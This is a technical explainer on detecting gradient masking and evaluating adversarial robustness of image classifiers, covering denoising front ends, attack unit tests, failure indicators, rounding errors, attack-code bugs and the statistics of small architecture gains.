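Some researchers hope that a well-designed first layer could make adversarial training unnecessary. In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani propose a first layer to filter adversarial noise. It combines a greater number of large filters with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

Large filters alone do not seem to be enough. When Singh and colleagues widened the filters in ConvNeXt-T's single-layer stem from 4 pixels to 7, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose only from 46.5% to 46.6%. Their network was adversarially trained and had no max-pooling, so this doesn't test the proposal directly. Experiments with a real denoiser show that a gain without adversarial training needs to be tested with an attack that bypasses the filter.

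### A denoising front end

Boytsov and colleagues put DnCNN, a small convolutional network for removing image noise, in front of a classifier that had already finished training. DnCNN has a skip connection, which carries the input past the convolutional layers and combines it with their output. The front end therefore computes

f(x) = x + r(x)

where r is a learned correction. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end, using PGD adversarial training for about one epoch with a learning rate of around one millionth.

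The 2024 version of their paper gives the combined networks' accuracy at the usual values of ε, on 500 CIFAR-10 and 200 ImageNet images. PGD used 50 steps and five restarts.

| Dataset and classifier | No attack | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
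| ImageNet, ViT | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

Without the front end, PGD reduced all four classifiers to about 0% accuracy. With it, PGD seemed almost harmless, and the front end barely lowered accuracy on clean pictures. But BPDA, which here ignores the front end when computing gradients, fooled the classifiers on essentially every picture, so the front end had added no robustness. The recipe worked every time on three datasets and several types of classifier, so the result did not come from one unlucky training run.

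These networks fail several of the standard checks. Their accuracy did not reach zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the whole picture. Black-box attacks also lowered accuracy far more than gradient attacks did. As a control, the researchers attacked three ordinary adversarially trained networks with PGD and with a version of PGD that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss. The estimated-gradient version left accuracy on those networks 9 to 13 points higher than standard PGD did. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a front end, it cut accuracy to 5%, compared with 88% under standard PGD.

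On a single CIFAR-10 network, the full AutoAttack ensemble would expose the masking because it includes Square Attack, but the ensemble is less reliable on ImageNet. Square Attack left the ViT with 21% accuracy with the front end and 18% without it. Because Square Attack is a random search with a limited number of queries, it misses about a fifth of the breakable images on this classifier, so the masking could still have inflated an AutoAttack score by many points.

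### How a smooth layer with a skip connection can mislead PGD

This front end is differentiable and has no thresholds, randomness or vanishing gradients, which researchers usually associate with gradient masking. Designers add skip connections to help gradients flow.

The one-input example from the first section shows how such a layer can still mislead an attack. The base model has a margin of 3 − 10x, and the attacker can move x by up to 0.4. Now put this front end before it:

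f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in a picture. But the slope is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points.

PGD starts at x = 0 with steps of 0.1. The slope is positive at 0 and at 0.1, so the attack moves right to 0.2. There the slope is about −2.7, so it moves back to 0.1 and then alternates between the two points, never reaching x = 0.3, where the model starts to fail. BPDA treats the front end's slope as 1 and reaches x = 0.4 in four steps, where the margin is about −1.

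The skip connection passes x through and contributes a slope of 1, but the correction added to x can contribute a much larger slope. Even a tiny correction can dominate the gradient if it changes quickly enough as x changes.

Boytsov and colleagues' measurements are consistent with their front end working this way, but don't show that it does. They traced the gradients through a ResNet-152 with and without a front end, and in both cases found no infinite or undefined values and only a modest proportion of very small gradients. But the extreme values tended to be 10 to 100 times larger with the front end.

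The training setup may explain why the front end learned to do this. Adversarial training normally lowers the loss by making the whole network more robust. Here the classifier was frozen, and the front end could barely change in one epoch at such a low learning rate. Making the gradients less useful to PGD may have been the easiest way to lower the training loss. If so, multi-step adversarial training does little to prevent masking when only a small part of the network is trained.

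### Randomised ensembles block the remaining attack

Square Attack succeeded against the single CIFAR-10 networks, but randomness can block it. A random ensemble of three ordinary networks resisted Square Attack but not PGD (see the section on AutoAttack). The front end resists PGD but is vulnerable to Square Attack, so Boytsov and colleagues combined it with a random ensemble.

Their best ensembles of three networks with front ends scored as follows. The attack in the third column is APGD with averaged gradients, followed by Square Attack.

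| Dataset | No attack | APGD and Square Attack | BPDA | Best RobustBench model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

Networks with almost no robustness therefore matched or beat the scores of the most robust models then on the leaderboard, and were more accurate on clean pictures. Their leads on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are within the sampling error of such small tests, but their lead on CIFAR-100 is not. RobustBench's ban on randomised models would have kept these ensembles off the leaderboard, but it would not protect a researcher running the same attacks privately.

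The researchers also checked whether AutoAttack fails against random ensembles in general. They built ensembles from three different kinds of adversarially trained network, with no front ends. Plain PGD left 64% to 67% accuracy, well above the 30% to 52% that the individual networks averaged under the same attack. AutoAttack left 29% to 47%, slightly below those averages. So AutoAttack worked despite the randomness when the gradients were not masked, and the high scores in the table depend on both randomness and masking. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* likewise found that common PGD-based attacks are too weak against such ensembles, and designed an adaptive attack that defeats the ensembles.

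Randomness can also get into a test by accident. Dropout switches off random units during training, and it stays on if the tester forgets to switch the network to evaluation mode. A new layer that masks gradients could then resist Square Attack as well.

### Adversarial training made the masking worse

The most relevant case for claims about architecture is a classifier that already has some real robustness. Boytsov and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially at three values of ε, added front ends, and attacked all of them at ε = 8/255. Each column below except the last also includes the attacks from the columns to its left. The last column gives accuracy on perturbations that APGD computed without the front end.

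| Model | ε in training | No attack | Gradient attacks | Adding Square Attack | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Ensemble | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

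The version of the paper published in 2025 gives the same headline figures for the first ensemble.

Square Attack reduced the CIFAR-10 front-end networks to about 1% accuracy when the classifier was trained ordinarily. When the classifier was adversarially trained, it left the single networks with 41.0% to 60.8%, so even the full AutoAttack ensemble overestimated their robustness by at least 17 to 26 points. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to break by random search, so Square Attack becomes less reliable at exposing masking. Architecture researchers nearly always work with adversarially trained networks, so the further drop in accuracy from Square Attack, which AutoAttack runs last, may understate how much their gradients are hidden.

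AutoAttack also ranked the three ensembles in the reverse of their order under transfer attacks. The ensemble with the weakest training scored highest under AutoAttack, and the one with the strongest training scored lowest. If the transfer results are a fair guide, a researcher who used AutoAttack to choose among these designs would have picked the least robust one.

### Testing a stem for the same problem

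Like the denoising front end, a convolutional stem is a small, differentiable stack of convolutions, so being built from ordinary parts doesn't prove that its gradients are useful. There are still good reasons to expect less masking in Singh and colleagues' networks. They trained the stems together with the rest of the network for at least 50 epochs, so training could lower the loss by making the whole network robust. Their ℓ∞ gains were also at most a few points and disappeared on some architectures, whereas the denoising front end produced huge gains on every classifier.

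A stem is harder to bypass than a denoiser. The denoiser's output is almost the same picture as its input, so an attacker can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. This doesn't work for a stem, which outputs feature maps that differ from the input in size and meaning. Perturbations transferred from the separately trained patch-stem network may also work poorly.

Averaging the gradient over nearby points is a simple alternative. In the one-input example, a single gradient has the right sign 53% of the time. The average over 100 random points close to x has the right sign about 92% of the time, because the ripples mostly cancel and the underlying slope of 1 remains. Unlike the sawtooth in the last section, a convolutional stem with GELU has no jumps that would make this averaging fail. Running APGD with averaged gradients on both the patch-stem and the convolutional-stem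 network would therefore be a fairly direct test that needs little compute. If accuracy fell noticeably more on the convolutional-stem network, part of its gain would be due to masking.

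## How can researchers tell whether the attack itself is at fault?

A classifier's accuracy under attack can be high because a layer hides gradients or because the attack has a bug. Running another attack may show which is the cause, but the new attack may be faulty too. Researchers can also test an attack directly by running it on a problem where they know an adversarial example exists.

### Planting an adversarial example

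Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a "unit test", the programmer's term for a small check with a known right answer. It works on one test picture at a time:

1. Draw 999 random pictures from a region slightly smaller than the allowed one, and one picture from a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value has moved by exactly ε.
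2. Run these pictures and the original through the network as far as its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the 999 inner pictures and one for the corner picture. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip this test picture.
4. Move the new decision boundary close to the corner picture, so that few other pictures lie on its side.
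5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this two-class network, and record whether it changes the prediction.

The corner picture is within the allowed changes and gets a different prediction, so a perfect attack would succeed every time. The score is the share of test pictures on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%. As a control, researchers run a random search with roughly as many tries. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy.

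The rounding layer from the first section shows how an attack fails. Let ε be 0.46. The value 10x rounds to 5 at the corner, x = 0.46, and to 4 or less at the inner points, where x is at most about 0.44. A new last layer can separate the corner from the inner points, so an adversarial example exists at 0.46. PGD started at x = 0 never moves because the gradient there is zero. Without the rounding layer, the same attack reaches 0.46 in five steps.

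Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of thermometer encoding and k-WTA. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences. Nobody had broken the remaining two, but their low scores led Zimmermann and colleagues to find a serious mistake in each evaluation.

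One training method had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The network used batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using averages over the data. The evaluation code had not frozen those averages, so the network's behaviour changed while the attack ran. After the averages were frozen and PGD was raised from 20 steps to 75, the attack found the planted example 100% of the time and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. A study that adds or moves normalisation layers could easily make this mistake on only one of its two networks.

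The other defence rejected pictures that a detector flagged as adversarial, but the attack used to evaluate it did not target the detector and had a success rate of 26%. An attack on both the classifier and the detector had a success rate of 99% and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test also works on newer defences. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) ran it on "Ensemble everything everywhere", using that defence's original evaluation code. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of their critique, reports that the attack found the planted example only 60% of the time. This was good reason to distrust the defence's reported accuracy before anyone had built a stronger attack.

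### What a pass leaves open

An attack that fails the test will probably overestimate robustness, but one that passes may too. Two of the 13 original evaluations passed despite being badly flawed. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack worked properly, but the code made it move away from the network's predicted class instead of the correct class. On pictures the network already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The unit test can't reveal this error because its two-class network classifies every original picture correctly.

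The other false pass was Feature Scattering, where the planted examples were too easy to find. Random search found them more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner pictures instead of 999.

The test must also be hard enough to expose a weak attack. One defence kept 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the planted example, PGD and APGD succeeded less often while FAB still succeeded every time, so only a hard test distinguished FAB from the two weaker attacks. But a test can also be too hard. Attacks that broke four of the defences still failed the test, either because they could have been stronger or because the planted examples were harder to find than the real ones. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting and ease it until the attack succeeds almost every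 time, then check that random search still does much worse.

Because the test replaces the last layer, it can't detect masking there unless it is adapted. Wang's prototype stage, for example, would need a version of the test that keeps the hard assignment of pictures to classes. The pass mark is also coarse for checking claimed gains of one or two percentage points. Suppose an attack finds every planted example on the base model and 96% of them on the modified network. It passes both times, but the difference suggests that the new layer hinders the attack. A comparison of architectures should therefore report both scores, measured at the same difficulty.

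### Indicators of attack failure

The unit test shows that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor and colleagues recorded what happens during the attack and defined six indicators, each tied to a particular failure and a remedy.

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is unusable | It is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| The loss is erratic | It changes by at least 10% on average within a tiny distance of the picture | Average over random draws or nearby points |
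| The attack discards a success | Its last picture fails, but an earlier one fooled the network | Return the best picture |
| The attack stops too early | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps, or larger ones |
| Success on a substitute network does not carry over | The picture fools the substitute but not the real network | A better substitute or loss |
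| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

The order of the repairs matters. Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, since a useless gradient would waste the whole run. After the run, they check the next three. If accuracy is still high and nothing else explains it, they try the unlimited attack.

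The third failure is a programming error. At the time of the study, it affected the PGD code in four of the most popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

Besides k-WTA, Pintor and colleagues repaired the evaluations of six defences, using 100 test pictures for each. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD on DLR | Repaired attack |
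|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an altered output layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Classifier with a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least one indicator was active in every original evaluation. None was active when the researchers ran 100-step PGD on an undefended network and on an ordinary adversarially trained one. The two APGD columns show why relying on a single loss is risky. Cross-entropy failed on defensive distillation, where DLR succeeded, and the reverse happened with the detector.

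Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the indicators is triggered. The indicators can also give false alarms. The team ran APGD on six more published robust models and judged all six evaluations unreliable, because attacks with no limit on the perturbation failed on at least two of the ten pictures they tried. Results from a later study, described below, suggest that this judgment was right for some of the models and wrong for others.

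### When rounding removes the gradient

Defensive distillation blocked attacks that used the cross-entropy loss because it made the logits so large that the gradients rounded to zero. The same rounding can happen by accident in undefended networks, where it looks like a difference in robustness between architectures.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot was marked or blank. They traced a ResNet-20's arithmetic by hand for two similar-looking marked bubbles, A and B. The last two rows below give each class's part of the error signal (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer).

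| | Bubble A | Bubble B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, marked and blank | 49.2 and −48.6 | 18.5 and −18.1 |
| Lead of the correct class | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Exact probability of the wrong class | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Error for the correct class, 32-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Error for the wrong class, 32-bit | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so both correct-class probabilities round to exactly 1 and their errors become zero. Near zero, 32-bit numbers keep full precision down to about 10⁻³⁸, so Bubble B's second error value stays nonzero. PGD can still use that value because its step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Bubble A's second value is too small to represent and becomes zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient.

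Bubble B's gradient isn't zero, but it can still give the attack a poor direction. With the first error value gone, the attack only raises the wrong class's score, whereas following an exact gradient would also lower the correct class's score.

The effect on a comparison of architectures can be large. The next table gives accuracy under APGD at ε = 16/255 for networks trained on the harder of two greyscale datasets.

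| Classifier | Cross-entropy | Score margin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 64.7% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VGG-16 | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Twins, a vision transformer | 0% | 0% |

The ResNet appears to be the most robust of the six under cross-entropy, but it ties for the least robust under the other loss. There were signs that the cross-entropy attack was at fault, because the ResNet's accuracy under it rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255 and stayed near that level when the attack could change every pixel completely.

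Mahmood and colleagues tested a remedy that removes the denominator from DLR, because the denominator needs a third class. The loss is then the margin between the two raw scores. Attacks using this loss reduced accuracy to zero on all six classifiers when the perturbation was effectively unlimited. A random start is less dependable because the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

### Rescaling the scores

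Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the scale at which rounding does the least harm. If the attacker multiplies every raw score by c, the part of the cross-entropy gradient that narrows the lead is

c · (1 − p₁) · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores before scaling, and p₁ is the top class's probability after scaling. The relative error is the rounding error divided by the size of this term, so the best c makes the term as large as possible. A large c pushes p₁ towards 1 and the term towards zero, and a very small c shrinks it directly.

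With two classes, if scaling changes the lead to t, the term is proportional to t / (1 + eᵗ), so the best scale makes the lead about 1.28, where this value peaks at 0.278. Bubble A's lead of 97.8 gives a value of around 10⁻⁴¹. An earlier method by some of the same researchers always scaled the lead to 1, where the value is 0.269, or 97% of the maximum. The new method recalculates the best scale at every step and improved on the old one by only a few hundredths of a point on most networks.

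These are some of their results for PGD with 100 steps, next to the AutoAttack accuracy from RobustBench. The first four networks are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| WideResNet, extra unlabelled pictures | 61.60% | 59.70% | 59.53% |
| ResNet-18, fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
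| WideResNet, MMA training | 47.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

On the first network, which has 81.30% accuracy without an attack, PGD on cross-entropy overestimated robustness by at least 39 points, and rescaling removed nearly all of that error. On ordinary networks, rescaling usually lowered accuracy under attack by about two or three points. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the first network but less certain for the others, because with more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. Rerunning plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two effects.

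On the MMA-trained network, AutoAttack still broke another 7.3% of the pictures after the remedy, so something other than rounding was making PGD fail. Pintor and colleagues included this network and the WideResNet trained with unlabelled pictures among the six they called unreliably evaluated. They were right about the MMA network, but on the WideResNet PGD comes within 0.2 points of AutoAttack. The indicator was active on more pictures for the WideResNet than for the MMA network, so it is a poor guide to how much PGD overestimates robustness.

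### Errors in the attack code

An attack can differ between software libraries even when its name is the same. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how closely its curve of accuracy against ε followed the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Researchers comparing two architectures should therefore use the same library's version of the attack on both networks.

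Most errors in an attack make a network look too robust, but an attack that exceeds ε makes it look less robust than it is. The critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere" contained such an attack. Zhang and colleagues first reported that their attack left 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, examined the code and found that the perturbations were far too large. The corrected critique reports that they were up to ten times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that they were up to twenty times the limit, or 160/255 instead of 8/255.

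The corrected accuracies were 11% and 14%. The figures for plain PGD, transfer and EOT are the same in both versions, so the error affected only the final stages, which attacked again the pictures the model still classified correctly. Attacks with several stages are prone to this kind of error. If a later stage measures ε from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, the total change can grow by ε with each such stage.

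Fort argues that the defence keeps some robustness under properly limited attacks. The 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what random guessing would achieve. The 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from guessing, though a stronger attack could lower it. Both figures are far below the 62% and 48% measured under AutoAttack, so they don't support the original claim.

After the correction, the critique's researchers began saving the adversarial pictures and checking them with a separate script. Such a script needs only the original pictures, the altered ones and the real classifier. It can confirm that no pixel value has moved by more than ε and then count the classifier's errors, without using any of the attack's code. For a claim about architecture, the same script should check the pictures for both networks, because an attack that exceeds ε only on the base model would create a false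 gain.

### Automated screening in 2026

Some researchers want software to flag masking before anyone runs an expensive attack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, proposes a pre-check based mainly on the average size of the gradient:

score = average over test pictures of ‖∇ₓ L(f(x), y)‖₂

A score above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking. The full check adds two signals: a gap of more than 15 points between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes a lot under small random noise. It raises a warning if at least two of the three signals are present.

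Talluri reports that the pre-check detected 92% of known cases of masking, which is about 11 of only 12 cases. Talluri chose the 0.1 threshold to perform well on those same cases, so the result doesn't show how well the check would work on a new layer.

The formula also has the wrong sign for vanishing gradients, one of the most common kinds of masking, because a gradient that has vanished scores zero, which counts as healthy. The rounding layer would pass the full check even if a black-box attack broke it every time, because its gradient is zero and stays zero under small noise, so only one of the three signals could be present. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a constant can also change the gradient's size without changing any prediction.

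In a trial, the gradient score flagged two of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. One was the ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training from the rescaling table. PGD with rescaled cross-entropy came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on that network, so this was probably a false alarm. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need adjusting for other data and models, and that the gradient score is less informative for layers without a derivative. Even a well-adjusted version would miss small effects such as the masking in the MeanSparse networks, which inflated robust accuracy by about two points, far below the 15-point gap the check requires.

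AI agents that write attacks are more promising, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered images through the real network. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini and colleagues reported that one agent broke 75% of the exercise-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises.

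The agents in the final version of the study did better on real defences, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence of robustness on its own, because an agent can make the same mistakes as a human attacker. Researchers can run the unit test on an agent's attack, just as they would on their own, and use the separate script to check that the attack stayed within ε.

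## How much evidence does a gain of one or two points need?

Suppose the attacks on both networks pass the checks in the last section, and the network with the new layer is still one point ahead. Even if gradient masking doesn't explain the lead, the layer may not be the cause. The new network may have trained for longer, on more images, or with a luckier random seed. One point is also only 50 of the 5,000 images RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

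### Training choices that outweigh the layer

Singh and colleagues improved the training of their ImageNet networks in three successive steps. The table shows how many points each step added under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The last row shows how many points the convolutional stem added after those steps.

| Change | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a trained ordinary classifier | +4.5 | +7.3 |
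| Add heavy data augmentation | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | +2.1 | +4.8 |
| Replace the patch stem | +0.9 | +4.0 |

Smaller choices can also produce gains of this size. On ConvNeXt-T, training with a two-step attack instead of a one-step attack added 1.1 points, as did training with APGD instead of PGD. Testing at a higher image resolution added 0.2 to 2.2 points to various networks without retraining.

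Even an identical recipe can favour one architecture. ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 2.5 points before the heavy augmentation, by 7.3 points after it, and by 4.6 points once both had trained for 300 epochs. The gap depends on which recipe the two networks share, so a fair test also has to put equal effort into tuning the recipe for each one.

A claim about a layer therefore needs these controls:

- the same training pictures, including synthetic ones, and the same augmentation
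- the same pretraining, which has to include the new layer
- the same training attack, schedule and code, with equal tuning
- a similar number of parameters and a similar amount of computation per picture
- the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, applied to pictures outside the test set
- several seeds for each network, with every result reported
- the same test resolution and software versions

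Models with similar parameter counts can need different amounts of computation. RobArch-S, a redesigned ResNet-50 from Peng's group, has 26.1 million parameters to the original's 25.0 million, but needs 6.3 billion operations per picture to the original's 4.1 billion. Software versions can also affect accuracy, and *RobustBench* reports that different versions of the same libraries changed one model's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by up to 0.16 points.

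Researchers also need to retrain the base model themselves. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, rebuilt a published CIFAR-10 recipe from the papers and their released code. Their network reached 59.92% under AutoAttack, while the original paper reported 63.58%. They checked their code and settings carefully but couldn't find the cause. If a team copies its baseline from a leaderboard, a difference like this inflates or shrinks the claimed gain.

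### How a transformer's lead shrank from ten points to one

Bai and colleagues (2021), who reported the GELU results on ImageNet, mainly studied whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. They argued that the two are about equally robust when their sizes and training match.

Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with ReLU kept 26.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues later measured 36.56% for the ViT-S from the same study, a lead of about ten points. But the ViT-S used GELU, and the ResNet-50 with GELU scored 35.54% in the same re-evaluation. That reduces the lead to 1.0 point, or 51 images. Changing the activation function is also a change of architecture, but the ReLU ResNet-50 listed by Peng and colleagues did nearly as well when trained against a stronger attack.

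The transformer's score varied just as much in later work. Four groups' versions of ViT-S, all with 22.1 million parameters, scored 36.56%, 37.88%, 39.24% and 44.04%. This 7.5-point spread comes from training alone, so comparing two published networks is weak evidence about their architectures unless their training recipes match.

The tie also holds only for the ℓ∞ bound. Under ℓ2 attack, Bai and colleagues' transformer kept 41.40% accuracy and their ResNet-50 18.16%.

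### Sampling error

Once the controls are in place, the next question is whether the gain would survive on a different set of pictures. *RobustBench* uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. If A is the measured robust accuracy and n the number of pictures, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

SE = √( A(1 − A) / n )

At A = 58% and n = 5,000, the standard error is 0.70 points. For two networks tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.99 points. A one-point gain would then be about one standard error, and two equally accurate networks would differ by at least that much 32% of the time by chance.

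Comparing the networks picture by picture is much more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for language models, and the same formulas apply to any test with right and wrong answers. Most pictures are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these cancel out of the comparison. Let b be the number of pictures that survive the attack only on the new network, and c the number that survive only on the base model. Then

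gain = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If b is 150 and c is 100, the gain is 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.32. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score of 3.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which also recommends paired comparison, describes a z-score of 1 as very weak evidence, 1.96 as the conventional standard and 5 as beyond doubt.

The same one-point gain can be much weaker evidence if the networks disagree more often.

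| Survives only on the new network | Survives only on the base model | Gain | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 250 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 550 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

Readers can't tell which row applies from two accuracy figures alone, so researchers should publish the result for each image. Choosing the best of many designs weakens the evidence further. If someone tries 20 layers that have no effect, the chance that at least one beats the base model by 1.96 standard errors or more is about 40%, if the trials are independent.

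### What the standard error leaves out

A small standard error doesn't rule out masking, because a larger sample measures ΔA more precisely without separating ΔR from Δs. MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 standard errors even without pairing, but it became a loss under BPDA. Repeating the same attack doesn't rule out masking either, because the attack can miss the same pictures every time. *RobustBench* reports a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points across four AutoAttack seeds on each of four models.

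The formula also treats the two trained networks as fixed, but a claim about a layer's effect should hold for the networks that training usually produces. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds, without adversarial training. Accuracies around 90.5% and 91.0% were equally common, so the seed alone could explain a half-point difference.

Much of this variation between seeds may come from which pictures happen to be in the test set. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a similar network 60,000 times. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only about 0.03 points on the whole population of such pictures. Each seed got a different handful of borderline pictures right, and seeds that scored above average on one half of the test set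 did no better than average on the other half. The paired standard error already includes most of this noise, because it counts each picture that one network gets right and the other gets wrong.

It doesn't include differences that affect a whole run. Jordan found that these differences were large when training was unstable, and adversarial training can be unstable.

### Masking that comes and goes with the seed

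Li and colleagues' TRADES experiments from 2024 are an extreme case, with masking in seven of ten seeds at one group of settings.

Suppose a new layer has no effect, and every run has a 70% chance of masking. If researchers train the base network and the new network once each, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that only the new one masks its gradients. Judging by the two runs compared in the first section, the new network would then score about four points higher under PGD. There is also a 21% chance that only the base network masks its gradients, in which case the new network would score about ten points higher under AutoAttack. That lead would be real for those two networks, but it would come from the random seed rather than the layer.

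With three seeds each, the chance that all the new networks show masking and none of the base models do falls below 1%. Researchers should report both PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for every run, because a masked run stands out by the larger gap between the two scores. The gap was 18 points in Li and colleagues' masked run and 4 points in the other. Averaging the scores across seeds first could hide this difference.

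### RaWideResNet: a gain of 38 pictures

RaWideResNet-70-16 shows how these problems combine. Peng and colleagues derived its design from three rules:

1. Keep the ratio of the network's width to its depth within a set range.
2. Start with a convolutional stem instead of a patch stem.
3. In each block, use a smooth activation function and squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that averages each channel over the picture and uses the averages to decide how strongly to weight each channel.

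The redesigned network reached 71.07% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, WideResNet-70-16. Both were trained with 50 million synthetic images. None of the new parts has a threshold or a jump, so there is no particular reason to suspect gradient masking.

The gain is 0.38 points, or 38 of 10,000 pictures. Without pairing, its standard error is 0.64 points, which gives a z-score of 0.6. With pairing, the gain would reach 1.96 standard errors only if the networks disagreed on fewer than about 380 pictures. That seems unlikely, because Jordan's figures imply that two runs of the same ordinary recipe disagree on about 420 CIFAR-10 pictures, even though each gets only about 560 wrong. The attack succeeds on nearly 2,900 pictures for each of the two robust networks, so there are probably many more borderline cases.

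Peng and colleagues' other experiments provide stronger evidence. Their full set of changes helped on the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, and consistent gains across datasets, network sizes and training methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

But those experiments can't show which change helped the record network, or whether any did. A plain WideResNet already begins with a convolution, and networks trained with this recipe commonly use SiLU, so the main differences are probably the width-to-depth ratio and squeeze-and-excitation. The two networks also came from different groups, and Debenedetti and colleagues' failed replication differed from the original result by almost ten times the gain.

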